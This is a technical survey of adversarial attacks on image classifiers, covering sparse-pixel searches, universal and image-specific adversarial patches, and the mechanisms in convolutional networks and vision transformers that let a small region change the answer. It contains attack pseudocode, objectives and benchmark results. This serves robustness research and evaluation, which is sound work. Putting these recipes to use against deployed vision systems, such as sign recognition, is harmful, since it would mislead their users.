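Sparse-PGD needs fewer iterations than Sparse-RS, which makes it practical for generating attacks during training. Zhong and Liu found that it was clearly stronger on most networks when both ran for fewer than 1,000 iterations. With 10,000 iterations and 20 pixels, both succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image against a normally trained network, so that test doesn't show which is stronger. In the same test, SparseFool failed on 17.5% of images and PGD0 on 0.4%.

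In a transfer test with 20 pixels, changes that Sparse-PGD made on a VGG11 network fooled a ResNet-18 in 40% to 44% of cases, compared with 28% for changes from Sparse-RS. But when Sparse-PGD attacked the ResNet-18 directly in this test, it succeeded in only 51% to 53% of cases, far below its near-perfect result in the main experiment. The two experiments evidently used different settings, and the transfer rates may not reflect either attack at full strength.

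### Running three attacks as one test

A weak attack can make a network look safer than it is. Croce and colleagues tested two MNIST classifiers that other researchers had presented as robust. An earlier attack limited to 12 pixels had produced robust errors of 31% and 23%, and Sparse-RS raised them to 55% and 51%.

To lower this risk, Zhong and Liu combined their attack with Sparse-RS in a test called sparse-AutoAttack. It runs unprojected Sparse-PGD, then projected Sparse-PGD, then Sparse-RS, each for up to 10,000 iterations. An image counts as broken if any run breaks it, and later runs test only the images that are still unbroken.

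Sparse-PGD accepts every step, even one that raises the margin, so a misleading gradient can lead it far from a successful attack. This happens most on networks trained against sparse attacks. Sparse-RS avoids this problem but uses many queries on useless pixels, especially in large images.

### Letting the gradient suggest and the margin decide

GRS combines the two approaches in one search. It uses the gradient to suggest swaps, but keeps a swap only if the true margin falls:

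```
Choose k random pixels and give each a random colour.
Compute the margin and the gradient, and start an empty block list.
Repeat until the margin is negative or the steps run out:
    Set q, the number of pixels to swap, which shrinks over time.
    If either group has fewer than q pixels off the block list, clear the list.
    Draw q unchanged pixels to add, slightly favouring high predicted gains.
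    Draw q changed pixels to drop, strongly favouring low predicted contributions.
    Put all the drawn pixels on the block list.
    Restore the dropped pixels.
    Give each added pixel the extreme colour with the largest predicted gain.
    Compute the new margin and gradient.
    If the margin has fallen, keep the new image and clear the list.
    Otherwise, go back to the previous image and its gradient.
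```

For example, suppose a pixel has the colour (0.2, 0.9, 0.3), and the margin's gradient is −0.5 for red, +0.1 for green and −0.2 for blue. To lower the margin, the attack should raise red to 1, lower green to 0 and raise blue to 1. The predicted gain is 0.5×0.8 + 0.1×0.9 + 0.2×0.7 = 0.63.

GRS draws pixels with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is how many standard deviations a pixel's score is above the average. The "temperature" T controls how closely the search follows the ranking. For additions T is 4, so a pixel two standard deviations above average is about 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. For removals T is 1, and the ratio is about 7.4.

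The two temperatures differ because the gradient ranks pixels more accurately when the attack has already changed them. On the normally trained ImageNet network, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings was 0.43 for removals and −0.17 for additions. With T = 1 for additions on two other ImageNet networks, the search kept returning to the few highest-scoring pixels and failed on 11% to 13% of images, compared with 7% to 8% at T = 4. The block list also discourages this repetition.

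Using the gradient to choose colours helped less. On hard images, the colour it indicated was the best of the eight extreme colours 23% of the time on the normally trained CIFAR-10 network and 21% on the ImageNet one, compared with 12.5% by chance.

The developers also tested the method with parts removed. When GRS accepted every candidate, the share of images it failed to break rose from 6.0% to 17.5% on CIFAR-10 with five pixels, and from 3.3% to 27.3% on ImageNet with 50. Removing all use of the gradient from an earlier version raised the CIFAR-10 figure only from 5.8% to 7.1%. On that network, the attack gets most of its strength from the acceptance rule, which Sparse-RS already had, and little from the gradient.

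### GRS against the ensemble

The developers tested GRS and sparse-AutoAttack on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with up to 10,000 steps per attack. The table shows the share of images that normally trained networks still classified correctly after each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Images and pixel limit | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
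|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 pixels | 8.7% | 18.6% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 pixels | 0.2% | 4.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, 20 pixels | 23.9% | 42.7% | 20.0% | 17.6% | 17.2% |
| ImageNet, 50 pixels | 3.7% | 21.9% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, 100 pixels | 0.3% | 6.6% | 1.7% | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Attacks succeed much more often when they can change a few more pixels. With three pixels, sparse-AutoAttack failed on 20.6% of CIFAR-10 images in a smaller test, and with ten it failed on almost none. Attacks need more pixels to fool models on ImageNet photographs. The Sparse-RS result with 50 pixels agrees well with the earlier one by Croce and colleagues, who failed to fool a ResNet-50 on 4.2% of a different set of photographs.

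GRS is about as strong as the ensemble on these networks, but not stronger. Most of the differences in the table are too small to rule out chance. The exception is ImageNet with 100 pixels, where the ensemble succeeded on every photograph that GRS did, plus six more. With 50 pixels, GRS also did clearly worse in one of three runs that started from different random choices.

GRS did better in the paper's main results. Across 18 settings, which exclude the 20-pixel and 100-pixel tests on ImageNet, it was significantly stronger than the ensemble in eight, level with it in nine and weaker in one. All eight wins and the one loss came on networks trained to resist some kind of attack. In the loss, GRS failed on 6.4% of images and the ensemble failed on 4.7%.

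For normally trained networks, the reason to use GRS is therefore that it needs less computation. If a backward pass, which computes the gradient, counts as two forward passes, 10,000 steps of GRS take as much computation as 30,000 forward passes. The ensemble's three runs take up to 70,000. The ensemble needs that much only for images that its first two runs fail to break, so GRS saves the most on these hard images and little on those that the first run breaks.

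The measured times somewhat overstate the saving. On the normally trained CIFAR-10 network, GRS took 138 seconds per 1,000 images and the ensemble's three attacks took 527 seconds, or 3.8 times as long. But the comparison ran all three attacks on every image, which sparse-AutoAttack does not do in normal use. The official Sparse-RS program also took more than half of the 527 seconds, although Sparse-RS needs the fewest passes through the network. The developers ran these tests themselves, and when the paper came out they had not yet released their code as promised.

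An attacker could use some of the time saved to repeat the search. On CIFAR-10 with five pixels, two runs of the earlier version of GRS from different random starts together failed on 4.6% of images, compared with 5.7% for the ensemble, using up to 60,000 forward passes. One longer run, with nearly as much computation as the ensemble, failed on 5.2%. Restarting apparently helps when a search has settled on a poor set of pixels.

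Even the strongest attacks miss some vulnerable images. On ImageNet with 20 pixels, sparse-AutoAttack failed on 17.6% of images and GRS on 17.2%, but both failed on only 15.0%. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper limit, since a better search might succeed on some of the remaining images.

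## How is an adversarial patch made?

An attacker makes a patch by pasting a draft into one or more pictures, measuring how the model's scores change, and adjusting the draft's colours until the model's answer changes. Choosing the position is much easier than for scattered pixels, because a 50×50 patch fits into a 224×224 image in only 30,625 places. Most of the work is in choosing the colours, since a patch of that size has 7,500 colour values. The attack can change these values in small steps, so the gradient is a better guide than it is for scattered pixels.

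For most photographs, an attacker who uses a normally trained network's gradients can make a patch that fools the network on that photograph while covering 1% to 3% of the picture. A patch that must work on any photograph generally needs to be larger. A patch made using one network rarely makes another network output the attacker's chosen label.

### One patch for any photograph

Brown and colleagues set out to make a patch that would change the label of any photograph to "toaster", wherever it appeared in the picture. They describe the pasting with an operator, A(p, x, l, t). It takes the patch p, applies a transformation t, such as a rotation or a change of size, and puts the result into the image x at location l. The attack looks for the patch that maximises

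average over x, t and l of log P(target | A(p, x, l, t))

where P is the probability that the network gives the target class. The average covers a collection of photographs and random transformations and locations. Athalye and colleagues had introduced this approach, called expectation over transformation, earlier in 2017 to make 3D-printed objects that networks misclassified from different angles. Averaging over photographs as well is what makes the patch universal.

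It is impossible to test every combination of photograph, transformation and location, so the attack draws a random sample at each step:

1. Draw a few photographs, and a random location and transformation for each.
2. Paste the transformed patch into each photograph.
3. Run the network and record the log-probability of the target class.
4. Trace the gradient back through the pasting and the transformation to the colour values of the patch, and average it over the photographs.
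5. Move each colour value slightly in the direction that raises the average, and keep it within the valid range.

Suppose one patch pixel has a red value of 0.40 and the sample contains three photographs:

| Photograph | Placement | P("toaster") | Slope for the red value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street | top left, turned 10° | 0.02 | +0.60 |
| Dog | right, upright | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Table | bottom, turned −15° | 0.90 | +0.06 |

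The average slope is 0.12, so with a step size of 0.5, the red value rises to 0.46. This makes the patch slightly worse for the photograph of the dog but better on average. The next step uses other photographs and placements, so a colour that helps in only one setting gains little over many steps.

Because of the logarithm, training focuses on photographs where the patch still fails. When the target's raw score (its value before conversion to a probability) rises slightly, log P rises by about 1 − P times as much. This factor is 0.98 for the street photograph but only 0.10 for the table photograph, where the patch already works.

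Brown and colleagues used five ImageNet networks: Inception-v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They made some patches using a single network and tested them on the same network. They made another using all five and averaged its success over the five. To simulate an attacker without access to the target, they made a patch using four of the networks and tested it on the fifth. The control was an ordinary picture of a toaster. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random locations in 400 test photographs and counted how often the network classified the photograph as a toaster.

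The optimised patches worked far better than the toaster picture. *LaVAN* estimates from Brown and colleagues' success-rate curves that, with access to the network, a patch had to cover about 10% of the image (a square of about 71×71 pixels in a 224×224 image) to succeed about 90% of the time. The patch made on four networks needed still more area. *PatchAttack* (Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2020) notes that it could not fool the fifth network at a high rate when it covered less than 10% of the image.

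A patch can also be disguised. Brown and colleagues tried keeping its colours close to those of a chosen picture, such as a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign. This leaves the attack less freedom, and according to *LaVAN*, the disguised patch had to cover about 35% of the image for a success rate similar to an undisguised patch's.

### Fitting a patch to one photograph

An attacker who knows which photograph the model will receive can use a smaller patch. *LaVAN* placed its patches, which covered about 2% of the image, near the corners to avoid the main object. Its objective is also different. It works with the network's raw scores and maximises

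score of the target class − score of the original class

Each step therefore raises the score of the wanted answer and lowers the score of the unwanted one. According to the paper, using raw scores makes the search faster because the raw scores of different classes do not affect one another as probabilities do.

The attack put the target class first in 91% of trials on Inception-v3 and gave it a probability of at least 90% in 79% of trials. The network misclassified the image in 98% of trials. The paper gives the number of trials as 100 in one place and 110 in another. The patches could contain pixel values outside the valid range, which the paper compares to shining a very bright torch into someone's eye. No image file can store such a patch, so these rates show how sensitive the network is rather than what an attacker could achieve with a real image.

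These patches also depended heavily on their exact surroundings. When the researchers shifted one by a single pixel, the network returned to the original class with high confidence. A patch failed in other photographs unless the researchers copied a strip of its original surroundings along with it. Each patch had been optimised in only one position, so the optimisation did nothing to make it work elsewhere.

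### Choosing the position as well

*LaVAN* fixed the patch's position before optimising its colours. *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches* (Rao, Stutz and Schiele, 2020) let the patch move while its colours changed. The attack is white-box and untargeted. After each colour update, it tests the patch two pixels further up, down, left and right. If any of these moves increases the model's error, the attack makes the one that increases it most. Otherwise the patch stays in place.

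For example, suppose the error is 1.2 at the patch's current position and would be 1.1 after a move left, 1.5 right, 1.3 up and 1.2 down, so the patch moves right. Testing four directions means running the network five times per step instead of once. A version that needs less computation tests one random direction.

Rao and colleagues used 8×8 patches on 32×32 images, which is 6.25% of the area, and kept them out of the central 10×10 pixels. They attacked normally trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The table shows the share of images that the networks got wrong:

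| Position of the patch | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 9.7% | 2.7% |
| Fixed, near the top left corner | 99.9% | 12.5% |
| Random | 100.0% | 95.4% |
| Random start, one direction tested per step | 100.0% | 98.3% |
| Random start, four directions tested per step | 100.0% | 98.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the patch was large enough to work almost anywhere. On traffic signs, the position made a large difference, but moving the patch step by step accounted for little of it. Rao and colleagues ran each attack 33 times per image and counted the attack as successful if any run succeeded, so even the "random" attack searched over up to 33 starting positions. Moving the patch during the run added only about three percentage points. It helped more against networks trained to resist patches, where fewer positions work.

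A patch that moves only two pixels at a time can get stuck near a poor starting point. Zhong and Liu avoid this by extending Sparse-PGD, their attack for scattered pixels, to patches. The extended attack keeps a score for each possible patch position instead of each pixel. An 8×8 patch has 25 × 25 = 625 possible positions in a 32×32 image. The gradient for a position is the sum of the gradients over the pixels the patch would cover there. The patch goes to the position with the highest score, so it can jump across the image in one step. The method can also place several patches at once, or patches shaped like hearts or letters.

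### Learning to place textures

A black-box attacker has to find the patch's colours and position by querying the model. A 20×20 patch has 1,200 colour values, so early black-box attacks used plain rectangles to avoid most of this search. In 2016, Fawzi and Frossard used a form of random sampling to search for good sizes and positions for such rectangles.

Yang and colleagues replaced the sampling with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which choices work. A small neural network gives a probability to each possible coordinate of a rectangle and draws the coordinates one after another. The attack pastes the rectangles into the photograph, queries the target model and calculates a reward. For an untargeted attack, this is

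reward = ln(1 − P) − area/σ²

where P is the probability of the true class and σ controls the penalty for covering more of the image. If a rectangle lowers P from 0.9 to 0.2, the first term rises from −2.30 to −0.22. The attack then makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely and repeats the process. It learns from scratch for every photograph.

Plain rectangles hide parts of the picture but add little that resembles the target class, so they do poorly in targeted attacks. Yang and colleagues therefore built a dictionary of 30 textures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They took training photographs of a class, used the network VGG19 to find the regions most important for recognising it, and summarised the texture in those regions. They then sorted the summaries into 30 groups and generated one texture image for each group. The attack chooses a texture, which part of it to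 crop, and where to paste the crop. If one textured square is not enough, it adds another.

The table shows results on ResNet-50 for 1,000 photographs, with textured squares that each cover 4% of the image. An untargeted attack could use up to four squares and a targeted attack up to ten. For untargeted attacks, "accuracy" is the share of photographs that the network still labelled correctly. It was 72.8% before the attack.

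| Patches and search method | Untargeted: accuracy | Area | Queries | Targeted: success | Area | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey rectangles, sampling | 0.4% | 18.1% | 10,000 | 23.2% | 71.5% | 50,000 |
| Coloured rectangles, learning | 0.0% | 5.4% | 9,681 | 25.9% | 18.5% | 28,361 |
| Textured squares, sampling | 1.1% | 5.4% | 3,523 | 99.8% | 10.9% | 14,345 |
| Textured squares, learning | 0.3% | 5.1% | 1,137 | 99.7% | 10.0% | 8,643 |

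In the targeted attacks, most of the improvement came from the textures. Random sampling with the texture dictionary succeeded as often as reinforcement learning, and its patches covered nearly the same area. Learning mainly reduced the number of queries, by about 40% in the targeted attacks and two thirds in the untargeted ones.

The query counts don't include the computation needed to build the dictionary. Yang and colleagues generated 30,000 textures with 10,000 optimisation steps each, a total of 300 million steps on VGG19. An attacker has to build the dictionary only once, but also needs training photographs of the classes the target model recognises.

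These success rates also depend on using several patches. When Croce and colleagues allowed the attack only one, an untargeted 20×20 patch succeeded on 46% of photographs with VGG and 49% with ResNet. A targeted 40×40 patch succeeded on 5% with VGG and 6% with ResNet. The smaller patch covered 0.8% of the image and the larger one 3.2%, far less than in the original tests, so the drop reflects the smaller area as well as the limit of one patch.

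### Random changes of colour and position

Patch-RS, by Croce and colleagues, makes a random change and keeps it only if it helps the attack, as their random search for scattered pixels does. Patch-RS needs neither a dictionary nor a second network.

```
Fill the patch with random squares in extreme colours and place it in the image.
Query the model and record the loss.
Repeat until the attack succeeds or the queries run out:
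    On every fifth step, move the patch to a random nearby position.
    On all other steps, recolour a random square inside the patch.
    Query the model on the new image.
    If the loss has fallen, keep the change. Otherwise, undo it.
```

As in that search, the loss is the margin in untargeted attacks and depends on the target class in targeted ones. The recoloured squares and the distance the patch can move both shrink over time. Towards the end, the search changes only one colour channel at a time. Targeted attacks use a larger patch, which has more content to adjust and fewer possible positions, so the search moves it on every tenth step.

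Changing colour and position in separate steps makes it possible to judge each change on its own. If a step changed both, a good new colour could be rejected because the new position was bad.

Croce and colleagues compared the attacks on 500 ImageNet photographs. The limit was 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones, in which each photograph had a random target class. They also ran Rao and colleagues' attack in two forms: with the true gradient, and as a black-box attack that estimates the gradient from queries. The table shows success rates:

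| Attack | 20×20 untargeted, VGG | 20×20 untargeted, ResNet | 40×40 targeted, VGG | 40×40 targeted, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAttack, one patch | 46.1% | 49.0% | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| Rao and colleagues, estimated gradient | 55.1% | 40.6% | 23.9% | 18.4% |
| Patch-RS | 87.8% | 79.5% | 72.7% | 55.6% |
| Rao and colleagues, true gradient | 98.3% | 82.2% | 99.4% | 94.8% |

Untargeted Patch-RS usually succeeded quickly or not at all. The median was 429 queries for VGG and 438 for ResNet, including failures. The mean for VGG was 2,160, with more than half of that coming from the 12% of photographs on which the search used all 10,000 queries without success. Targeted attacks needed far more queries, with medians of 14,407 for VGG and 34,775 for ResNet. A higher query limit would probably have raised their success rate, particularly on ResNet.

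How the patch is recoloured matters less than the overall design. When Croce and colleagues replaced the recolouring method with that of Square Attack, a random search developed for dense attacks, success rates fell by only one to two percentage points.

The white-box attack is stronger than random search for patches in all four columns, and by a wide margin in the targeted tests, although random search had beaten the white-box attacks of its time for scattered pixels. The difference is probably because a patch's colours can change gradually once it is in place.

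Requiring the pixels to form one region makes the attack much harder. With the same query limit, 50 scattered pixels fooled the two networks on about 95% to 98% of photographs, while a 20×20 patch, which changes eight times as many pixels, succeeded less often. Even the white-box patch attack reached only 82.2% on ResNet.

### Why universal patches need more area

A patch made for one photograph only has to overcome the evidence for one object. The attack can also choose a position where the classification is easier to change, and colours that work with the surrounding pixels. A universal patch can't be tailored in this way because it has to work on many photographs, so its colours are a compromise. In the earlier example, the red value went up although a lower one would have worked better on the photograph of the dog. A universal patch also has to be strong enough for the photographs that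 the network classifies most confidently, whereas an image-specific attack only has to be as strong as each photograph requires.

Rao and colleagues found that the normally trained network misclassified every CIFAR-10 test image with image-specific 8×8 patches, but 74.8% of them with a universal patch of the same size aimed at one class. Part of the gap may arise because the image-specific patches did not have to produce a particular wrong answer.

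Croce and colleagues adapted Patch-RS to make universal, targeted patches. The search scores each candidate on 30 photographs, placing the patch at a random location in each. It draws new photographs and locations every 10,000 queries to keep the patch from becoming too specialised, and stops after 100,000 queries. They made 50×50-pixel patches, which cover 5% of the image, for ten random target classes and tested them on VGG with unseen photographs.

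| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Transfer from ResNet, two gradient methods | 1.3% and 3.3% |
| Estimated gradients, two methods | 35.1% and 45.8% |
| Random search with Patch-RS | 70.8% |
| Random search with Square Attack | 72.9% |

The two random searches performed about equally well, since the difference between them was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. On the same network, Patch-RS had succeeded on 72.7% of photographs with image-specific targeted patches of 40×40 pixels. A universal patch needed 56% more area for about the same success rate, though this comparison is only approximate because the query limits differed.

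An attacker with access to gradients may need only a smaller patch. *LaVAN* also made universal patches, using 100 training photographs and a new random location at each step. For testing, it placed every patch in the bottom right corner. With valid pixel values and 2% of the image, the patches produced the target label on 74.1% of 100 unseen photographs. This is consistent with the figure of about 10% for Brown and colleagues' patches, because that figure was for a 90% success rate and their patches had to work at random locations and under rotation.

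Such averages hide large differences between classes. In *LaVAN*'s results for valid pixels, patches aimed at "baseball" succeeded in 98% of attempts on pictures of bananas, while patches aimed at "volcano" succeeded in 6%. Pictures of hatchets resisted nearly every target except "baseball". A universal attack tested on only a few classes could therefore look much stronger or weaker than it is.

### Patches on networks they were not made for

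Yang and colleagues also found low transfer rates, similar to the 1% to 3% in Croce and colleagues' test. They made universal patches for all 1,000 classes on VGG19, each covering 9% of the image. The patches produced the target label 98.2% of the time on VGG19 but at most 1.7% of the time on four other networks, though they still lowered those networks' accuracy by 10 to 16 percentage points.

Making a patch on several networks at once helps somewhat. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-Patch*, used Brown and colleagues' method to make ten 50×50 patches, each for a different target class, on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together. They pasted every patch into 5,000 photographs with random rotations and shifts, and published the resulting 50,000 images as a quick test that anyone can run on a new model. They ran it on 127 models, including these:

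| Network | Accuracy, no patch | Accuracy with patch | Target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (used to make the patches) | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-18 (used to make the patches) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet (used to make the patches) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception-v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50 trained against dense attacks | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
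| Best of three networks trained on extra data | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |

On the three ordinary networks not used to make the patches, the target label was the top prediction in 2% to 11% of cases. This is higher than in the tests with a single source network, but the networks differ too much between the studies to attribute the whole increase to using three source networks. The target was more often among the five most probable labels, as in 32.6% of cases on GoogLeNet.

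The fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because any patch hides part of the photograph. Pintor and colleagues therefore also tested randomly generated patches on all 127 models. A model's accuracy with random patches closely tracked its accuracy on unaltered photographs. The link was weaker with optimised patches, so their effect depends on more than the model's general accuracy. GoogLeNet's fall of 23 percentage points still combines the effect of the optimised content with the effect of covering 5% of the picture. The rate at which models predict the target label is better evidence of transfer, because a random patch would seldom produce one particular label out of 1,000.

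A good result on this test is weak evidence that a model is safe. Pintor and colleagues present it as a first, approximate check, since an attack designed for the model itself would be stronger. All the models they tested also date from 2022 or earlier.

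## Why can such a small region change the answer?

A small region can change the answer because vision networks combine information from the whole picture, and most of them do not limit how much one place can contribute. In a convolutional network, the effect of a changed pixel spreads from layer to layer, and a few very large values can dominate the average taken near the end of the network. In a vision transformer, one altered tile can take most of the weight that would otherwise go to the rest of the image.

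### How a change spreads

A convolutional layer computes each of its output values, called features, from a small window of the previous layer. With 3×3 windows that move one position at a time (a stride of 1), each pixel lies in nine windows, so changing it can affect a 3×3 square of features. In the next layer, the square grows to 5×5. Every layer adds one position on each side, so after L layers the square has a side of

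2L + 1

After 16 layers of 3×3 convolutions, a single pixel can affect a square 33 positions wide, enough to cover a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image if the pixel is near the centre. A 224×224 photograph would need about 112 such layers, but real networks need far fewer because they shrink the grid along the way. Once a layer has halved the grid's width, each step across the grid spans twice as many image pixels.

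The formula gives the area a change can reach, but the effect may fade before it gets that far. Pixels near the edge also reach fewer features. After five layers, a central pixel can affect 11×11 = 121 features and a corner pixel only 6×6 = 36. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, found that patches fooled ResNets more often near the centre of the image. The main object is usually there too, so they repeated the test on photographs with the object in a corner. Central patches still worked best, which suggests the network's structure is at least partly responsible.

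### One large value among 49

Many convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, end with a 7×7 grid of features and average its 49 cells to compute the class scores. Suppose every cell contributes 3 to "cat" and 1 to "toaster". The averages are also 3 and 1, so the network answers "cat". A patch then raises one cell's contribution to "toaster" to 101:

toaster score = (48 × 1 + 101)/49 = 3.04

The cat score is still 3, so the model now answers "toaster", even though 48 of the 49 cells favour "cat". The attack works because a cell's value has no upper limit. If each cell could contribute at most 10, the toaster score could not exceed 58/49, or about 1.18.

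*PatchGuard* (2020), a provable defence, uses features that each depend on a small part of the image. The patch can therefore affect only a few cells of the feature grid, and the attacker has to create abnormally high values in them. In an ordinary network, the patch can affect many cells, so the attacker can also combine smaller changes across the grid.

### Following a single pixel through the network

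Vargas and Su measured how far a one-pixel change spreads in a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They ran the network on the original and altered images and subtracted one set of features from the other at every convolutional layer. For each position, they kept either the largest or the average difference across the layer's filters to produce what they call a propagation map.

In one successful attack, the difference began as a small spot and strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's grid. In a failed attack on a picture of a horse, the difference spread at least as strongly, but the network's confidence only fell from 99% to 52%. In another failed attack, on a picture of an airplane, it also spread widely, but confidence fell by one percentage point. In a third, the difference had almost disappeared by the last layer. Averages over 318 successful and 682 failed attacks were similar,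 although the failed changes tended to lie further from the centre.

To change the answer, the perturbation therefore has to spread and also push the features in a direction that favours another class. A propagation map mainly shows the size of the differences rather than their direction.

For each successful attack, Vargas and Su made the same colour change at a randomly chosen neighbouring pixel. The change still worked in 33.1% of cases with LeNet and 31.3% with ResNet, compared with less than 5% at a random position anywhere in the image. They concluded that the vulnerable parts are receptive fields, the areas of the image that feed into particular features, rather than individual pixels or neurons.

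The overlap between neighbouring pixels' windows partly supports Vargas and Su's explanation. Two adjacent pixels share six of their nine windows in the first layer. After five layers, each can affect 121 features, 110 of which they share. But Vargas and Su also argue that a convolution gives the same result for a change at either pixel, which is generally wrong because a filter has a different weight for each position in its window. About two thirds of the changes failed when moved to a neighbouring pixel. Neighbouring pixels also tend to show the same part of the same object, so the picture's content could partly explain why the other changes still worked.

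The tests used only 32×32 images and two networks, and the propagation maps covered only one of those networks, the ResNet. In larger photographs, the same change may fade more often. Vargas and Su also suggest that the altered pixel diverts the network from the object, but they did not test this.

### Is the patch the most salient object?

Brown and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation for patches. A photograph may show several objects, but an ImageNet classifier has to give one label, so it must learn to pick out the most "salient" object, the one that stands out most. They thought a patch works by being much more salient than anything real. They also believed, but did not test, that an object detector, which labels each object separately, would label a toaster patch as a toaster and leave the other objects' labels unchanged.

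Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) provide some support in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*. They used Grad-CAM, a method that draws a heatmap of the regions that contributed to a given label. Grad-CAM weights each feature by how strongly that type of feature raises the label's score, then adds up the results at each position. In tests of the network VGG19 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, an ordinary targeted patch covered 8.2% of the image but received 76.26% of the heat.

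Tests based on gradients alone gave different results. *LaVAN* repeatedly adjusted entire patched images until the Inception-v3 network returned to the original label, and recorded where the adjustments fell. There was often as much adjustment outside the patch as inside it, and in two examples most of the adjustments fell outside the patch, though the paper showed only a few images. Gu and colleagues measured the effect more systematically on ResNet-50, where a patch covering 0.5% of the image accounted for only 0.55% of the gradient for the wrong label.

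The averaging example shows how both results could be true. The altered cell supplies 101 of the 149 units behind the toaster score, or 68%, so a map that accounts for the size of feature values will highlight it. But every cell has a weight of 1/49 in the average regardless of its value, so the gradient is the same for every cell. A gradient shows where a further small change would affect the score, which may not be the area that produced the answer. The studies also used different networks and patch sizes, so this is only a possible explanation.

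A patch can also change the label without standing out on a Grad-CAM heatmap. When Subramanya and colleagues penalised heat inside the patch while making it, the patch's share of the heat fell to 6.80%, less than its share of the image area. The network still gave the target label on 77.88% of photographs, down from 99.98%. Nothing outside the patch had changed, so the patch must have caused the new label even though the heatmap didn't highlight it. The salience explanation still fits ordinary patches fairly well.

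### How one tile can take most of the attention

A vision transformer turns each tile of the image, often 16×16 pixels, into a list of numbers called a token. A 224×224 image gives 196 tokens, and many models add a "class token" that collects evidence for the label. In each layer, every token produces a query, a key and a value. The network compares each token's query with all the keys, converts the matches into weights that sum to 1, and uses those weights to average the values. This step is called attention:

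weight of token j = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zᵢ)

Here zⱼ measures how well token j's key matches the query. If all 197 keys match equally well, each token has a weight of about 0.5%. If one token's zⱼ is 10 higher than the others, its weight rises to 99.1%, and the other 196 tokens share the rest. An attacker can also raise a token's weight in a transformer, whereas a cell in the 7×7 grid has a fixed weight and needs a huge value to dominate.

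*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains why one key can attract many queries at once. In trained transformers, queries often form one cluster and keys another. Moving a single key towards the query cluster can make it the best match for most queries.

To test the role of attention, Gu and colleagues measured how much of the gradient for the wrong label a one-tile patch accounted for. Its share was 2.21% on DeiT-small, a common vision transformer, four times its share on ResNet-50. They also divided every match z by a "temperature" above 1, which makes the weights more even. In the example above, a temperature of 2 would lower the dominant weight from 99.1% to 43%. The higher temperature made the transformers harder to fool and barely reduced their accuracy on unaltered images.

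Results for other designs support the same conclusion. MLP-Mixer, which also cuts images into tiles but has no attention, was fooled about as often as a ResNet. So was Swin, a transformer whose attention covers only a local group of tiles at a time.

More direct evidence comes from Lovisotto and colleagues' tests on DETR, an object detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer. They designed a patch to draw attention in the first transformer layer, without using the detector's final output. The patch covered less than 0.64% of the image, but it reduced one version's detection score from 54.4 to 2.1 out of 100, even though the score excluded objects that the patch mostly covered. On another version, the score fell only from 53.0 to 29.5. Contrary to what Brown and colleagues expected, a patch can therefore hide objects elsewhere in the picture, at least if it is designed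 to do so.

Researchers are also looking for such mechanisms in robot models. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) switched a patch on and off to find an internal feature that responded to it.

### Are transformers weaker than convolutional networks?

Three studies compared the two designs by letting an attacker replace one 16×16 tile, or 0.5% of the image, with any content. The table shows the share of images that each network still classified correctly. Gu and colleagues counted only images that both networks had classified correctly before the attack.

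| Study | Place attacked | Transformer | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | various tiles | 38.5% (DeiT-small) | 69.4% |
| Fu and colleagues | a tile chosen for its influence | 6.3% (DeiT-small) | 24.0% |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | top left corner | 13.1% (DeiT-base) | 49.0% |

The second row comes from *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which chose the tile that received the most attention in the transformer or had the largest gradients in the ResNet. The transformer did worse in all three studies, but only Gu and colleagues trained both networks the same way. This matters because training can have a large effect on how often patches succeed. When Gu and colleagues added one normalisation technique to a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, patches fooled it on 51.3% of images, and with a second technique the rate was 71.1%.

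The gap also depends on the models chosen. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the larger DeiT-base and ResNet-152 were almost equal, at 22.1% and 22.6%. Adding a term that draws attention to the tile lowered DeiT-base's result to 19.0%. In Lovisotto and colleagues' tests on their DeiT-base model, targeting attention contributed less than better optimisation. Adding momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next, reduced robust accuracy from 36.0% to 16.8%. Targeting attention as well lowered it further, to 13.1%.

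Fu and colleagues disagree with Gu and colleagues about weaker changes. They found that transformers are more vulnerable when the attacker can change most of a tile by a large amount, and less vulnerable otherwise:

| Change allowed | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 pixels in one tile, any colour | 69.0% | 57.0% |
| About 250 pixels in one tile, any colour | 7.9% | 24.0% |
| About 250 pixels anywhere, any colour | 3.6% | 0.2% |
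| One tile, each value by at most 8/255 | 66.8% | 51.2% |
| One tile, each value by at most 128/255 | 14.5% | 24.6% |

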